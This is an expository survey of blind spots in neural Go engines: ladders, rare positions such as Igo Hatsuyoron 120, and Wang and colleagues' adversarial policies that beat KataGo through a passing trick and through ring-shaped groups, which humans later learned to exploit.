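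## Ladders in neural Go programs

For years the strongest neural Go programs misjudged ladders, which beginners learn in their first lessons, even though a value network can judge many capturing races without search. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board by repeatedly putting it in atari.

### How a ladder works

Go players name a point by its column letter, counted from the left and skipping I, and its row number, counted from the bottom. Suppose a black stone on F4 has white stones next to it on E4 and F3, and White also has a stone on E5. White moves first and starts chasing the black stone.

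| Move | Player | Point | Black's liberties afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | G4 | F5 |
| 2 | Black | F5 | F6, G5 |
| 3 | White | F6 | G5 |
| 4 | Black | G5 | G6, H5 |
| 5 | White | H5 | G6 |
| 6 | Black | G6 | G7, H6 |

After move 6 the pattern is the same as after move 2, one point further up and to the right. White has to pick the correct side every time. If White played G5 on move 3, Black would extend to F6, gain three liberties and escape. If White makes no mistake and no black stone interferes, the chase ends at the edge of the board, where extending no longer gains a second liberty, and White captures the whole group.

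If Black also has a stone on Q16, near the opposite corner, the first 41 moves are the same. On move 42 Black extends to Q15, connecting to the Q16 stone and gaining four liberties, so White can no longer give atari. White's stones are scattered along the diagonal, and Black can put two of them in atari with a single move. The Q16 stone is a ladder breaker, and White should not play G4 when it is on the board. A stone on N16, three points to the left, would not stop the ladder.

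### Why networks find ladders hard

Each layer of a convolutional network computes new numbers for every point on the board from the previous layer's numbers at that point and its immediate neighbours. The networks of AlphaGo Zero and its imitators group these layers into blocks of two, so information travels at most two points per block. A stone at Q16, twelve rows above G4, therefore can't affect what the network computes at G4 until the sixth block.

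Besides reaching the stone, the network has to learn to follow the diagonal, find the first stone in a strip about six points wide, and check its colour. A contributor to MikeKyle's forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness* thought a network could learn this rule, but that it was probably close to the limit of what training can find.

Self-play offers few examples of ladders to learn from, because a competent player who would lose a ladder does not play it out. In most of the half-finished ladders that appear, continuing was right.

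A ladder has almost no branches, which should make it easy to search, but MCTS adds one position per visit, so reading the example above to move 42 takes at least 42 visits to the same line. Facebook AI (2019) pointed out that a sampling search is unlikely to pick every correct move in a long sequence, which is also how playouts went wrong in capturing races. Programs like AlphaZero choose moves by the selection rule given earlier, not at random, so they are more likely to fail by stopping too soon. If the value network scores a half-finished ladder as won for White, running away looks hopeless for Black and the search spends its visits elsewhere. As with capturing races, the search also has to read the ladder again in every variation that contains it.

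### ELF OpenGo's ladder test

DeepMind had reported that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later than other basic Go knowledge. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) measured the problem in Facebook's open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, which they trained on 20 million self-play games. They took 100 games containing ladders from a server where an earlier version of the program had played, and extracted the decisive position from each. They tested the network on these positions, along with their rotations and mirror images, throughout training.

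The network's mistake rate on ladders fluctuated widely. It generally fell while the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) stayed fixed, rose when the researchers cut the learning rate, and then fell again. Searching with 6,400 visits instead of 1,600 generally reduced the mistakes, but some remained even late in training. By contrast, the network's agreement with professional players' moves had levelled off at about 46 percent after less than a tenth of the training.

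The researchers chose positions in which a ladder mattered, so the test does not measure how often ELF misread ladders in ordinary games. They suspected that convolutional networks have no built-in tendency to follow diagonals, and that they memorise particular cases instead. Facebook AI likewise thought that each extra length of ladder probably needed extra training. Neither explanation was tested directly.

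### Bigger networks and a broken ladder

Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, made similar mistakes. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela gave seven of its networks 2,000 visits each on four positions built around the corner described above. In one position, Black had a stone on Q16, so starting the ladder at G4 was a mistake.

| Blocks in the network | Policy probability of G4 | Visits to G4 | Started the broken ladder? |
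|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (earlier network) | 29% | 239 | no |
| 5 (later network) | 57% | 494 | no |
| 6 | 54% | 494 | no |
| 10 | 47% | 1,852 | yes |
| 15 | 93% | 1,983 | yes |
| 20 | 82% | 1,943 | yes |
| 40 | 3% | 4 | no |

The 10-block network gave Black's escape a policy probability of only 6 percent, and the search gave it 34 visits. The search followed the ladder for 21 moves, halfway to the point where Black connects to Q16, and stopped there with White's chance of winning estimated at 79 percent. Q16 was then only seven rows from the front of the ladder, well within a 10-block network's reach, so distance alone does not explain the error. The 6-block network searched more of the ladder and found a better move. xela concluded that the medium-sized networks had learned to discard unpromising moves before they could judge ladders accurately.

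The 40-block network rejected G4 with almost no search. Another forum member suggested that it might merely have learned to associate a black stone in that corner with a failed ladder, and proposed moving the stone one point at a time to test this.

A later 40-block Leela Zero network still had a serious blind spot for ladders. In a position where the ladder worked, a forum member had Black answer G4 with a stone in the ladder's path. Leela Zero recommended a reply for White that failed to restore the ladder, and only three of its 1.3 million visits to that reply tested Black's escape. When the forum member played the escape on the board, White's estimated chances fell within 2,000 visits. KataGo, with a 15-block network, handled the same position in 252 visits.

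### How Leela Zero judges a ladder

Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied how a 40-block Leela Zero network judges ladders internally. She ran the network without search on 50 pairs of boards, each pair differing only in whether there was a ladder breaker. The ladder's starting point and the breaker's position varied across pairs, which partly answers the objection that the network might recognize ladders in only one corner. The geometric mean probability of the move continuing the ladder was 39.7 percent without a breaker and 3.4 percent with one.

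To find the part of the network responsible, Du used activation patching. She ran the network on the board without a breaker, but replaced selected internal numbers with those from the matching board that had one. If $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ are the move's normal log probabilities without and with a breaker, and $\ell$ is its log probability after the replacement, the effect is

$$\frac{\ell - \ell_0}{\ell_1 - \ell_0}.$$

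An effect of 0 means that the replaced numbers made no difference, and 1 means that they accounted for all of it.

After each block, Leela Zero holds 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. Replacing channel 118 in the first five blocks changed only 1,805 numbers but had an effect of 79.9 percent, which corresponds to lowering the ladder move's probability from about 40 to about 6 percent. The next most influential channel had an effect of 15.7 percent. The information appeared about as early as it could have travelled from the breaker to the ladder.

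Channel 118 tracks ladder breakers but does not recognise ladders. When Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy changed completely but the channel barely changed. The channel covers only one of the four diagonal directions, and two colleagues found similar channels for the others. The network had therefore learned something more general than a list of memorised positions, but it learned it separately for each direction.

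It also judged ladders much less accurately when they had already run for an unusually short or long distance. Du attributes this to the rarity of long ladders in self-play, which fits Facebook AI's suspicion that the network learns different lengths separately. She could explain only part of how channel 118 forms, as the 154 components she identified as important accounted for about 40 percent of its effect.

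### Adding transformer layers

A transformer layer lets every point use information from every other point, so a distant stone can affect any point within a single layer. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. They trained both on a million games between strong human players.

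They then collected 1,655,000 ladders from human games, and in half of these the defender could escape. They froze each network and trained a small extra output on its internal numbers to predict whether the defender could escape. This method, called probing, tests whether the network already holds the information. On 166,500 separate ladders, the convolutional network's probe was right 59.15 percent of the time and the mixed network's 80.01 percent. Uncertain answers counted as wrong, so the first figure is not directly comparable with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

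The mixed network also did better on ring-shaped groups. But it still got a fifth of the ladders wrong, and a probe does not measure whether the network uses the information when it chooses a move. Both networks also learned from human games and were much smaller than the 40-block Leela Zero network, so the result is weak evidence of what a large convolutional network could learn from self-play.

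### KataGo's repair

A conventional program can solve an ordinary ladder exactly. It tries each atari and each escape until the group is captured or has too many liberties to chase, and it seldom has more than two moves to consider at each step. The original AlphaGo gave its network the result of such a calculation as an input. DeepMind left this input out of AlphaGo Zero to show that a program could reach the highest level of play without hand-made features, and Leela Zero and ELF did the same.

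KataGo restored ladder information to the network's input. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu 2019) describes this input as a stack of grids, each marking the points that have some property. Three grids mark stones that a ladder can capture, one for the current position and one for each of the two previous turns. Another marks moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. The network no longer has to work out whether a distant stone breaks the ladder, so it can use more of its capacity to evaluate how the ladder affects the game.

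KataGo's inputs also include three grids marking stones with exactly one, two or three liberties. Without them, a convolutional network has to count a group's liberties by passing information along its stones, which is hard when the group is large and winding. A comment under Du's article mentions positions in which Leela Zero could not tell that a large group was in atari. The grids show whether a group of any size is in atari, but not how many moves it takes to capture one. In an example from the same comment, a group has two liberties, but one is an eye and the opponent must make a preparatory move before filling the other, so capturing the group takes three moves.

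To measure how much KataGo's Go-specific inputs helped, Wu trained a version without them and without two small rules about passing. After about two days, this version was 161 Elo points weaker than the full one, and it had needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach that strength. The experiment did not separate the effect of the ladder inputs from that of the other changes.

The repair works only for a weakness that, like ladders, someone has noticed and can describe exactly enough to program. Chess programmers noticed fortresses long ago but have no comparably simple test for them. Even for ladders, the calculation covers only the standard pattern. In *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, sunshower posted a position in which a KataGo network chose a losing move after more than 500,000 visits because it relied on a ladder that did not work. An earlier KataGo network had no trouble with the position.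 Wu replied that the program was misreading a deep tactic that broke the ladder, and that he would see whether the position was useful for training.

The input can also make a network less likely to examine a broken ladder that is worth playing out. Occasionally a player should chase a group along a broken ladder because the forcing moves help to capture something on the far side of the board. Such positions are far rarer than ordinary ladders, so the input usually helps more than it hurts.

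### Did knowing about it win games?

Players knew about the weakness by 2018. One member of MikeKyle's thread wrote that it was very easy to lure Leela Zero into a bad ladder through a common corner opening, but gave no count of games.

In xela's thread, a strong amateur recalled that Leela Zero's 15-block networks tended to play as if ladders worked, while ELF tended to play as if they failed. Leela Zero's error was easier to exploit, because the program would start a losing ladder once the opponent had a breaker in place. Against ELF, an opponent could leave stones that a ladder could capture and hope that ELF would not start it.

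ELF's games against professionals are the best evidence of how much the weakness mattered. Four of the world's top 30 players each played it five times, with no time limit and extra pay for winning. In eight selected games, ELF's estimate of its winning chances sometimes dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders. ELF still won all 20 games because the professionals could not hold on to their advantages, though a stronger opponent, such as another program, might have.

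Lee Sedol's December 2019 win over the South Korean program HanDol is a weaker example. He won by capturing stones in a net, a loose enclosure that works without a chase. Uberdude, in *Lee Sedol v HanDol*, speculated that failed ladders around the net had confused HanDol, but noted that Leela Zero found the capture after a few thousand visits. Lee had a two-stone advantage in that game and lost the other two games, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match* (2020).

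Ju and colleagues took their test positions from human games because they knew of no established strategy for inducing ladders. Without such a strategy, researchers could not measure how often an opponent could win by inducing ladders.

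## Rare Go positions that self-play seldom reaches

Ladders are at least a threat in many ordinary games, but some other Go positions hardly ever arise, so a network that learns from its own games gets almost no practice in them. The best-studied of these positions is more than 300 years old.

### Igo Hatsuyōron 120

Inoue Dōsetsu Inseki, the head of one of Japan's Go schools, compiled the *Igo Hatsuyōron* in 1713 to train his strongest students. Its 120th problem covers the whole board with 141 stones, and the only instruction is that Black plays next. The professional Fujisawa Hideyuki and his study group spent 1,000 hours on it. Three amateurs, including Thomas Redecker, who runs the website Igo Hatsuyôron 120, then studied it for years. In the best line found by 2019, Black wins by 3 points.

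Much of the difficulty comes from a formation called a hanezeki. *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (Redecker, posting as Cassandra, 2019) shows it after 93 moves of the amateurs' solution. A black string of 20 stones winds up from the bottom of the board and has one liberty left, at O3. White, to move, could capture all 20 stones at once. That would decide an ordinary game, but here it would use up a turn in a larger race between White's stones on the left and a big black group in the upper right. If White captures at the wrong moment, White falls behind in the race.

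Black cannot simply rescue the string either. O3 is also the last liberty of three white stones, so Black could play there, capture them and connect the string. But that leaves a row of three empty points, and when White plays the middle one, Black gets only one eye there.

Both players therefore leave O3 alone for a long time and fight over liberties elsewhere. According to Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Variations of Our Solution (IIIb)* (2021), if Black has only six liberties in the race, White captures the upper-right group as well as the string. With seven, Black has no turns to spare. With ten, Black's group can survive and White loses by a very large margin.

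### How ordinary engines misjudged it

In September 2019 Redecker tested Leela Zero and the normally trained KataGo on the problem, stepping through the human solution and letting the search settle at each move. Writing as Cassandra in *AI & Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, he reported that the programs found the moves that begin the hanezeki, which Fujisawa's group had needed a long time to discover.

After that the programs made losing moves for both sides. KataGo, as White, blocked the path of the growing black string too early, and Leela Zero, as Black, captured the three stones at O3. In another line Black made a move that left its own upper-right group dead, and KataGo still gave White only a 43 percent chance of winning. The programs assumed a komi of 7.5 points, while the problem has none, so Black may have been losing whatever it played. That could explain some of Black's odd choices but not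 the 43 percent, because komi favours White.

Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019) lists three obstacles. Neural networks handle large capturing races badly, the network had probably never trained on a position like this one, and it does not learn while it searches. Because it does not learn during the search, it has to work out again in every variation that capturing the string fails, as it does with ladders. This does little harm in ordinary games because the network has trained on many similar positions. Wu expected that training the network on positions like this one would make the lack of learning during search stop mattering, and perhaps the weakness in capturing races as well.

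### A week of training on one problem

Wu took the strongest KataGo network of the time and continued its self-play training for a week on 28 GPUs, as he describes in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*. He changed where the games started and how they were scored:

- About 70 percent of the games started from the problem and the rest from an empty board, to preserve the network's general strength.
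- About a sixth of the problem games began at its starting position. The others began at random points in the human variations, which contained over 18,000 positions, or in lines that KataGo had come to prefer. Variations branch, so most positions lie near the end of the game. Wu weighted the choice so that early and late positions came up about equally often.
- KataGo received the positions without any human judgement of who was ahead or what to play.
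- In each game the komi was roughly the value that KataGo considered fair at that stage of training. A mistake worth one or two points could then change the winner, so the network had a reason to learn exact play.

KataGo learned the basics of the hanezeki within a day or two. In the middle of the week it misjudged one complicated race as a huge win for Black. White then began avoiding the hanezeki in the first ten moves, and often lost by 5 to 10 points in a more normal game. KataGo settled on the guzumi only in the last few days. This ugly-looking black move in the upper right, which human analysts had already found, affects the score by only a few points, and the network could not learn its value while it was still misjudging much larger fights.

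KataGo also found three new moves for White along the main line. One of them, at D7, works only as White's 94th move. By Redecker's count, it cut Black's winning margin from 3 points to 1. With all three moves, White won by one or two points, depending on the scoring rules.

The week of training did not make KataGo reliable throughout the problem. Wu reported that some of its estimates were still far off and that in some lines it needed tens of thousands of playouts to find the right move. Joachim Meinhardt, one of the three amateurs, later found a line in which KataGo failed to avoid a triple ko. A ko is a spot where the players can keep recapturing a single stone, and with three of them the game can go on forever, so it counts as having no result.

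### What the volunteers found

A volunteer continued the training for eleven months, mostly on two home graphics cards. Friday9i describes the routine in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*. He sent Redecker each new version of the network, Redecker looked for positions it misjudged, and these became starting positions for more self-play. When the network had learned them, Redecker looked for new weaknesses.

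The volunteers announced in February 2022 that they might have solved the problem. In their main line of 205 moves, White wins by one point, or by two if White had captured a black stone before the problem begins. The network found this line in less than four months, and seven more months of training did not change it, although the volunteers tried several ways to push the network towards other moves.

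A stable answer could also mean that the network had stopped exploring, so agreement between separately trained networks is useful evidence. According to Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026), Redecker trained a second KataGo network by a quite different method, and it reached the same score. The two networks still evaluate some moves differently. In Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *News From the Main Semeai World* (2026), Redecker describes a white move that his network tends to play but the other scores as clearly good for Black. He thinks this is probably because the other network has analysed the line less.

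A 2021 episode supports this explanation. Redecker reversed the order of two moves in a familiar sequence and reached a line that the network had hardly trained on. About half of the self-play games that started from this line contained mistakes, and more playouts did not reliably reduce them. After the volunteers added those games to the training data, the network played the line much better, though still not perfectly.

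The network's accuracy on a line seems to depend on how often it has trained on that line, even within a problem it has trained on for months. Nobody has tested this under controlled conditions. Wu called his run informal and left open whether it would replicate and whether training from the starting position alone would have worked.

### The Flying Dagger opening

The same remedy works for more ordinary positions. The Flying Dagger, a very complicated corner opening named after the professional Mi Yuting, has some variations that require unusual moves to avoid falling behind. Wu, posting as lightvector (2021), wrote in *Flying dagger tesujis* that some of these lines can be outright blind spots for programs trained without help.

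Self-play tends to preserve such blind spots. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes how Wu tried to repair this one. For 5 to 10 percent of the training, he used positions from outside self-play, including human games. Some positions came with a hint, a surprising move that the search had to examine more deeply. KataGo still played out every game itself, so it learned from the results whether the move was good.

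The release notes give no measurement of how much the network's play in the Flying Dagger improved, and they warn that its understanding may still be imperfect. They also say the new networks may be slightly weaker than the old ones in games between KataGo networks, perhaps because the new ones had to learn shapes that rarely come up in such games.

Wu later also used extra training positions for ring-shaped groups. Unlike the ladder calculation, this method does not require an exact description of the weakness, but somebody still has to notice it.

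### Opening books for the 9 by 9 board

Games on a 9 by 9 board are short, and a single point often decides the result. The KataGo project publishes opening books for this size, which are large trees of positions with an evaluation for each. The books use Tromp-Taylor rules with a komi of 7 points, which is probably the fair value and allows draws.

Wu began building them in early 2023 with KataGo's normal network, but it kept changing its evaluations and finding refutations of its own moves. He then trained a copy for about three months on only 9 by 9 games, including many positions that the old network had misjudged. The resulting network was much stronger on the small board.

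The program that builds the books also bans the search's top move in a position and searches again, then bans the next top move too. The search therefore eventually examines good replies properly, even those with a very low policy probability.

Even so, errors remain. In February 2026 Wu enlarged the 9 by 9 books by about 70 percent. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most main openings scored as draws stayed draws, but some lines a few moves in changed from a draw to a win or a loss, and some deeper positions flipped from winning to losing. To find the cause of a disagreement, a reader can play the old book against the new one until they reach the tactic that one of them missed.

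Searching longer does not always expose such errors. While building the 8 by 8 books, KataGo sometimes scored a line as a draw after millions of visits and later found that the line lost. These positions are much less exotic than a hanezeki. A network can misjudge even an ordinary position if one unlikely move changes the result and the network has seldom trained on that line.

### A board of separated columns

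Wang and colleagues built a position by hand that a beginner could win. Black's stones stand in separate columns, and a large white group lies on the right. If Black connects all the columns, it surrounds and captures the white group. There are two ways to connect each neighbouring pair, so if White plays between two columns, Black can connect them immediately. Otherwise, Black connects any two that are still apart.

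Following this rule always wins, but Black lost 40 percent of the games when KataGo played both sides. Wang and colleagues suggest that it is hard to follow the rule for many moves without a mistake. Playouts lost capturing races they should have won in the same way, by making a mistake somewhere in a long sequence.

A person who understands the rule can apply it to the tenth gap as easily as to the first, but KataGo has to work out each reply separately, using a network trained on almost no positions like this one.

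### Could an opponent bring these positions about?

Wang and colleagues point out that the engine might not allow a hand-made position to arise in a real game. The column board is useful for finding blind spots, but nobody has shown how to reach it from an empty board.

The hanezeki is nearly as hard to reach, because both players have to cooperate in building it. During Wu's training, White avoided it whenever the network scored it as bad for White. Ordinary engines misplay it for both colours, so an opponent who reached one would profit only by playing the fight better than the engine. The amateurs needed years of study to do that for one position.

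The Flying Dagger is much easier to reach because it begins with a common corner invasion, and a player can study the critical variations beforehand. But an engine that goes wrong there usually only falls behind, and a human opponent still has to keep the lead for the rest of the game. A prepared line from the 9 by 9 books could do more damage because little of the game remains afterward, but it would work only while the engine kept choosing the expected replies.

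An opponent can also create an unusual kind of position without any cooperation by copying each of the engine's moves on the opposite side of the board. Engines normally get no training against this strategy, called mirror Go. Wang and colleagues say that it occasionally wins games, but that the engine has most of the game to find, by chance, a good move that breaks the symmetry.

A position's rarity in ordinary games is a poor guide to whether an opponent can force it. Ring-shaped groups are very uncommon, yet Wang and colleagues' adversary produces them in game after game.

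## The ring-shaped groups that beat KataGo

After the hand-made board of separated columns suggested that KataGo had blind spots, Wang and colleagues set out in 2022 to train a program that would find one in ordinary play. They were not looking for ring-shaped groups in particular. Their first program won by a trick with the scoring rules. After they closed that loophole, a second program found the rings.

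### Training a program against one engine

The adversary trained by playing against a copy of KataGo whose network stayed fixed. It learned only from positions where it was to move, because learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo. It started from random weights, and its network had 6 blocks to KataGo's 40. In a game it could only place stones and pass, like any player, but during its search it could feed positions to KataGo's network and read the output, as anyone who downloads an open-source engine can.

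Ordinary MCTS treats the opponent as a copy of the searching program. The adversary's search uses the usual selection rule with its own network on its own turns, but on KataGo's turns it samples a move from KataGo's policy network.

Suppose a move sets a trap that only one reply escapes, and KataGo's policy network gives that reply a probability of 5 percent. An ordinary search that evaluates the reply correctly soon spends most of its visits on it, so the trap's average value falls towards 0. The adversary's search follows the reply on only about 5 percent of visits, so the average stays near 0.95 and the adversary sets the trap, even though the move loses to an opponent who finds the reply.

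This model of KataGo is exact only when KataGo plays without search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that ran KataGo's full search at each of its turns, but that multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. They mostly used the simpler model, even against a KataGo that searched heavily.

A network with random weights loses almost every game to KataGo, so at first the results teach it very little. KataGo's training method helps, since it also makes the network predict who will own each point at the end, and a lost game still contains that information. The researchers also used a curriculum. The KataGo project publishes its old networks, so the adversary began against an early one and moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold, at first 50 percent. (In concurrent work, Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind attacked a private copy of AlphaZero in a similar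 way.)

### The pass attack

Training the first adversary took about 20 days on a single graphics processor, or 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary claimed one corner, left the rest of the board to KataGo, and won by the scoring trick described earlier, placing a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and passing as soon as KataGo did.

Playing without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last stone it always put its chance of winning above 99.5 percent and on average predicted a win by about 135 points, although it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's small network estimated the adversary's chances at 98.6 percent, almost exactly the true figure, so such positions are not inherently hard for a network to judge. Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo misjudged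 them because they were too unlike anything in its self-play.

KataGo would have won under human scoring, and many Go players dismissed the result for that reason. A contributor to the Go forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* later wrote that the harsh criticism of this first version was mostly deserved. Wang answered that the team had used rules KataGo was trained on, so its training should have covered the technicality it lost on. Wu estimated that between a few percent and 20 percent of KataGo's training games used these rules or close variants. The team had also turned off KataGo's optional settings for passing early, as it might against a person.

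Wang is right that this is an error under KataGo's own rules, but KataGo avoids it with a little search. The adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent when KataGo used 8 visits per move. When the adversary had an exact model of KataGo's search, it still won 88 percent of games at 8 visits but only 8 percent at 16, and by 32 visits the attack no longer worked.

A hand-coded patch then let KataGo pass only when every remaining legal move lay inside its own pass-alive territory, the area held by groups that the opponent could not capture even if KataGo passed for the rest of the game. The pass attack lost all 1,600 test games against the patched engine. The patch made KataGo slightly weaker, and the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one at 2,048 visits.

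The patch also created a new weakness. In a mutual life, the right move is often to pass. The patched KataGo had to play a move, so it filled a shared liberty and lost its group. In one position the unpatched engine passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched one lost by 25.5. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up such positions consistently, but it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

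### The second adversary

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched engine. The curriculum ran from an early 6-block KataGo network without search to the strongest 40-block network with 131,072 visits per move. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur Go player, reviewed sample games from throughout the training to see how the strategy developed.

At first the adversary showed no consistent plan. After about 220 million training steps, it regularly got KataGo to build one huge group with few liberties, surrounded by kos and by single stones that KataGo could have captured. KataGo would often fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep some stones connected, and the adversary then captured the whole group. This worked only when KataGo played without search. From about 270 million steps, the group was usually a ring. Towards 500 million, the adversary had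 learned to make the decisive move several moves before the capture, and it began to beat KataGo even when KataGo used search.

The early 6-block network was by far the weakest of the victims, but it became harder to beat as the strategy developed. Pelrine attributes this to the many unnecessary defensive moves it made, as beginners do, some of which happened to save the group.

The finished adversary used 600 visits per move in these games:

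| KataGo's visits per move | Patched against the pass attack | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% |

The unpatched engine did no better than the patched one, so the patch is not the cause of these losses. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than any person. Wang and colleagues estimate that it passes the best human players at around 128 visits, and that at 512 its rating is over 600 Elo points above the top professional's. These figures are rough because they come from a chain of matches between programs, starting from ELF's 20 wins against professionals.

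The 72 percent win rate is less precise than the figures above because it comes from only 50 games. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 84 percent. Even 58 percent would mean an exploitability of at least 0.08, if the two sides played Black equally often. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in these games, which makes an engine somewhat weaker for a given number of visits. But 10 million visits is still a large search, which takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

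Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. Most of that went to running KataGo's search in the later stages, and the adversary played fewer than 2 percent as many training games as KataGo had. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's compute, won 94 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The adversary remained a poor Go player. Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. Its search still modelled its opponents as KataGo, which may be why it lost some games. It won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, the same boards on which it built rings, which suggests that it relied on the rings to win.

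### How a game goes

A ring is in danger when it surrounds an enemy group and other enemy stones surround it. If it lacks two eyes, it can survive only by making them, breaking out, or capturing one of the groups around or inside it. KataGo tends to score such a ring as safe and play elsewhere while the opponent fills the ring's liberties.

Pelrine annotated one game in detail on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. KataGo had Black and 1,600 visits per move.

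1. **Opening.** The adversary played poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo put its own chances above 90 percent. Most human experts would have agreed.
2. **Move 20.** The adversary began to build a small square-shaped group in one quarter of the board. By normal judgement the group was dead. Elsewhere the adversary stayed near the edges and left the centre to KataGo.
3. **Move 74.** The adversary began using the "dead" stones as part of an encirclement. Over the next hundred or so moves KataGo's stones in the top left joined into a ring, and the adversary closed in on them from outside.
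4. **Move 189.** The adversary made the decisive move. KataGo could have saved the ring on its previous turn, with a move that Pelrine thinks someone who had played for only a few months might find.
5. **End.** The game lasted until move 298, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

Pelrine suspects that the low moves near the edge matter too. They leave KataGo so strong in the centre that it can ignore moves there without seeming to lose anything, and the adversary uses those moves to build its wall.

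KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stays above 99 percent until a move or so before the capture. In one game at 4,096 visits, though, it swung during a ko fight. The estimate was 91 percent at move 248, below 1 percent at move 250, above 99 percent at move 254, below 1 percent at move 266 and 99 percent at move 268. The adversary captured the ring at move 273.

The adversary also built a ring, or came within one stone of one, in all ten of its losses that Pelrine examined. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but let KataGo rescue it, in some cases because the adversary's search assumed that KataGo would not see the danger. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement with moves that looked like ordinary ones for finishing a won game, so they are weak evidence that it had noticed the threat.

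The adversary would probably have won more often if it had modeled KataGo more accurately. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of those it had reached a winning position. When the researchers replayed the last winning position from each of the five games with a more accurate simulation of KataGo's search, the adversary found the winning move every time. Two of the positions needed only 10 simulated visits, and one needed 100,000.

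### How much searching helps

KataGo corrects the error once its search reaches the capture, so the time it needs depends on how many moves come between the last chance to save the ring and the capture.

Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won, and reran the search from there with more visits.

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo's first choice was a winning move |
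|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

These games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The finished version set deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in 25 of the earlier version's wins. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and reran it on them with a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

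Search therefore helps KataGo, but the adversary can be trained to overcome it. The positions come from games that KataGo lost, so they don't establish how often a billion visits would be enough in general.

### People learn the attack

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played the strategy himself, without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest bot available there at the time. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

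Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it three, five and nine extra stones. A professional with nine extra stones would beat any opponent practically every time, and Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo with two extra stones. Pelrine later beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096 visits.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, describes the method step by step. The attacker builds a small group inside the engine's territory, with barely enough room to live, and lets the engine surround it. The attacker then surrounds the engine's stones, just tightly enough to keep them from escaping, and starts filling their liberties. The attacker may seem to be losing the race by an ordinary count, but the engine often plays elsewhere. The attacker still must answer some of the engine's moves.

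The engine helps form the ring. In Pelrine's game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, his inner group was in place by move 36. By move 95, he had played so that KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in the ring. KataGo did so, and its mistakes came afterwards. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned after move 210.

The method still takes skill. Before Pelrine's results came out, a member of the *Potential rank inflation on OGS* thread got a KataGo bot to give up a large group but lost the game because they were too far behind on the rest of the board. Another member beat a bot that used 50 playouts per move. Pelrine is a 6 dan amateur, which the LessWrong post compares to an international master in chess. The post says its readers probably could not do what he did.

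People in the post's comments disagreed about whether a person had really beaten the engine. One commenter objected that the strategy came from a training run that used a good fraction of the compute used to train KataGo. The post's writer compared it to chess preparation, where a player who finds a refutation with a computer and remembers it at the board still wins the game. For judging the weakness, the simplicity of the idea matters more than who found it. Pelrine could apply the same plan from many positions without memorising move sequences.

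Nobody is known to have exploited the weakness before, although KataGo had been in wide use since 2019. The misjudgement itself was less of a surprise. Wu, posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, said he had tested ELF and Leela Zero on ring-shaped groups a couple of years earlier and both had great trouble with them. But people had not known that an opponent could produce the rings on purpose.

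### Other programs

Wang and colleagues ran their adversary against Leela Zero and ELF without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero with 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF with 80,000. It won these games by capturing ring-shaped groups.

Wang pointed out that a player who won 3.5 percent of games against the world's top-ranked human would be among the top 250 players, whereas this adversary loses to novices. The low win rates may also understate KataGo's weakness, because the adversary was still trying to predict KataGo's moves and kept getting them wrong.

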